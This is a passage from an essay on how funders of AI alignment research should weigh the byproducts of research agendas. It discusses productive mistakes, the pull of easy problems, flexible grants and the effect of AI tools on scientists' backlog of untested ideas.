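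When the rates are similar, byproducts cancel out of the comparison, even if they make up most of what the funder gets. In the original example, if a byproduct is worth 20, then A is worth 19 and B is worth 17.8. Byproducts supply about three quarters of A's value, but A is still the better choice because it is more likely to succeed.

Byproducts matter more when the agendas have almost the same chance of success. If B's chance were 4.9% instead of 3%, a byproduct would have to be worth only 2.5 for B to be the better choice. Byproducts can also decide the choice if one agenda's are more valuable. If A's byproduct is worth 5, B is the better choice when its own is worth more than about 7.4. A difference of that size is plausible, but a byproduct's value is the hardest thing to forecast about it, so B's supporters could easily convince themselves that the difference exists.

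Delay weakens the case for B. If only half the byproducts are put to use in time to matter, the required values in the table double, and a byproduct in the original example would have to be worth as much as full success.

A typical byproduct can also have negative value, if it mainly speeds up AI that nobody can yet control. An average harm of about 7 would cancel A's entire chance of success, and an average harm of about 4 would cancel B's. A funder should work out whether an agenda's byproducts would help or hurt before worrying about how common they are.

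Byproducts matter more when deciding whether to fund either agenda at all, because they don't automatically cancel out. Suppose the funder could spend the same money on AI policy work worth 8. Without byproducts, A is worth 5, less than the policy work. A 70% chance of a byproduct worth 5 raises A's value to 8.5, which is more than the policy work. But as GAO argued about NASA, other spending can have similar side effects. If the policy work also has a 70% chance of a side benefit worth 5, its value rises to 11.5, and A is again worth less.

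### Productive mistakes

Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal that existed in 2022, but he wanted more work on many of them. He thinks research advances through "productive mistakes", ideas that turn out to be wrong or incomplete but capture part of the answer. He takes the phrase from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who admired his friend Yutaka Taniyama's gift for making mistakes "mostly in the right direction". Their conjecture later led to the proof of Fermat's last theorem.

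Shimi's other examples include Copernicus, whose astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's, and Einstein, who built on many failed attempts to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism. All these cases ended well, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that many ideas that looked like garbage at first probably were garbage.

Most of Shimi's examples aren't byproducts either. Copernicus's mistakes helped later astronomers with astronomy. If a failed alignment agenda helps a later one succeed, the benefit still serves the original goal, and a funder who cares only about safety should count it in full. In the worked example, each percentage point that a failure adds to another agenda's chance of success is worth 1. Shimi's argument is therefore better support for a failed agenda than the biologists' use of sparse autoencoders.

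Another comment drew the same distinction, arguing that many strange ideas in the history of science solved some important problem, but alignment researchers need ideas that solve the alignment problem.

Shimi also argues for variety. He thinks it is wrong to ask which alignment researcher we would most like ten copies of, because the copies would all find the same kinds of evidence. The same applies to byproducts. If five groups already work on sparse autoencoders, a sixth will probably produce much the same tools, while an agenda with a different approach might produce something new. A funder can check a proposal's overlap with existing work much more easily than it can forecast a byproduct rate.

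### The pull of easy problems

John Wentworth argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that the field already gives too much credit for useful-looking results. He compares alignment researchers to the drunk in the joke who lost his keys in the park but looks under a streetlight because he can see better there.

Wentworth explains the pattern with two imaginary newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly realises she is getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same time on debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides to help a person judge the answer. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. If funders can see results but can't easily tell whether those results bear on the main problem, the field will fill up with people like Bob, whether or not he chose the right problem.

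If Wentworth is right, extra credit for byproducts would make this worse. An easy agenda can steadily produce software, datasets and papers that other people use, and its supporters can cite them all. In the worked example, B would look better every year to a funder who didn't ask whether it had moved any closer to full success.

His essay is weaker as evidence that this has happened. He assumes that most of the field works on easy problems, refers doubters to other essays, and accepts that in his model the easy problems could be the right ones. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, who in his experience can see how to approach the hard problems. He doesn't compare their output with everyone else's.

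The story of Alice also leaves out the value of reporting a failure. If she wrote up why her approach failed, as the Google DeepMind team did with sparse autoencoders, she could save the next person several months. A funder could pay for a clear report, so that she had something to show for her work.

Ren and colleagues share some of Wentworth's complaint but disagree about the cause. They blame abstract alignment theory, which they found to be a poor guide to which benchmarks track capability, and want to replace it with measurement. They would direct researchers to problems that making models bigger won't solve. Wentworth similarly wants work on the problems most likely to prevent survival, although he would expect to identify them by hard thinking, and Ren and colleagues would expect to do it by experiment.

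### Paying for surprises after they appear

If nobody can forecast an agenda's byproducts, a funder can wait for one to appear before deciding whether to support it. Coburn recommends that funders actively encourage changes of direction in at least some of their grants, and that they tolerate failure. She also suggests longer-term support for researchers, who may otherwise put their job security ahead of a promising lead.

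For example, a funder with $10 million could spend $9 million on the agendas most likely to succeed and keep $1 million to follow up on any byproducts. By the time it spent that $1 million, it would know what each byproduct was, who wanted to use it and whether it seemed likely to help safety. These questions are much easier to answer about an existing result than about a proposal.

Letting grantees change direction is riskier for an alignment charity than for NIH. A medical researcher who leaves diabetes for kidney disease is still working on health, but an alignment researcher who follows a surprising result may end up improving a commercial product. Grants could fix the goal and leave the method open, much as the Air Force did for the Navaho missile. Researchers could drop their original plan but would have to explain how the new one would help safety.

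### AI-assisted research and the backlog of ideas

AI tools could change how many byproducts researchers find and how many they leave unused. In a survey of 637 scientists by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (*AI in Science*, 2026), about 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. Hall (*Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, 2026) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

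The survey recruited scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Codreanu also told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that the study had not assessed the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering. If most were poor, the backlog would matter much less.

If some of the ideas AI generates are good, AI could increase both the number of discoveries and the number of missed ones. Suppose a research group has 100 plausible ideas a year, can test 50 and would find one in ten valuable. AI gives it 200 ideas and saves enough time to test 60.

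| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas | 100 | 200 |
| Tested | 50 | 60 |
| Valuable ideas found | 5 | 6 |
| Valuable ideas left untested | 5 | 14 |

Alignment researchers may be able to test a larger share, because many of their experiments run entirely on computers. Codreanu expects faster progress in such fields, but says they still need computing power, good data and good benchmarks. The problems with safety benchmarks could therefore become a bottleneck. People also have to check what AI produces. Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time on checking.

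AI may also influence which ideas people test first. About half of the scientists in the survey said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), an analysis of 207,000 research sessions, found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well and not on the problems they call hardest, according to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). This resembles Wentworth's complaint about alignment. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists exploring new directions often ask AI to propose what to investigate, so a model's bias toward familiar topics could spread to many laboratories at once.

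However, most scientists in the survey by Codreanu and colleagues said AI gave them better access to ideas from other disciplines. A biologist who has never read an alignment paper could ask an AI model how to find patterns in unlabelled data and learn about sparse autoencoders that afternoon. AI could therefore help researchers discover some overlooked papers decades earlier.

The same progress reduces the counterfactual value of some byproducts. Hall reports that AI has already solved open problems in mathematics. If AI can prove a theorem or write a piece of software within days of someone needing it, an agenda that produced it years earlier has saved almost no time. Results that depend on long experiments should keep their value longer, as should people with years of training.

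Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question that agents raise for policymakers and science funders. If ideas keep getting cheaper to produce while tests stay expensive, a funder who wants more useful byproducts may do better to pay for testing results from past agendas than to choose the next agenda for its possible byproducts.
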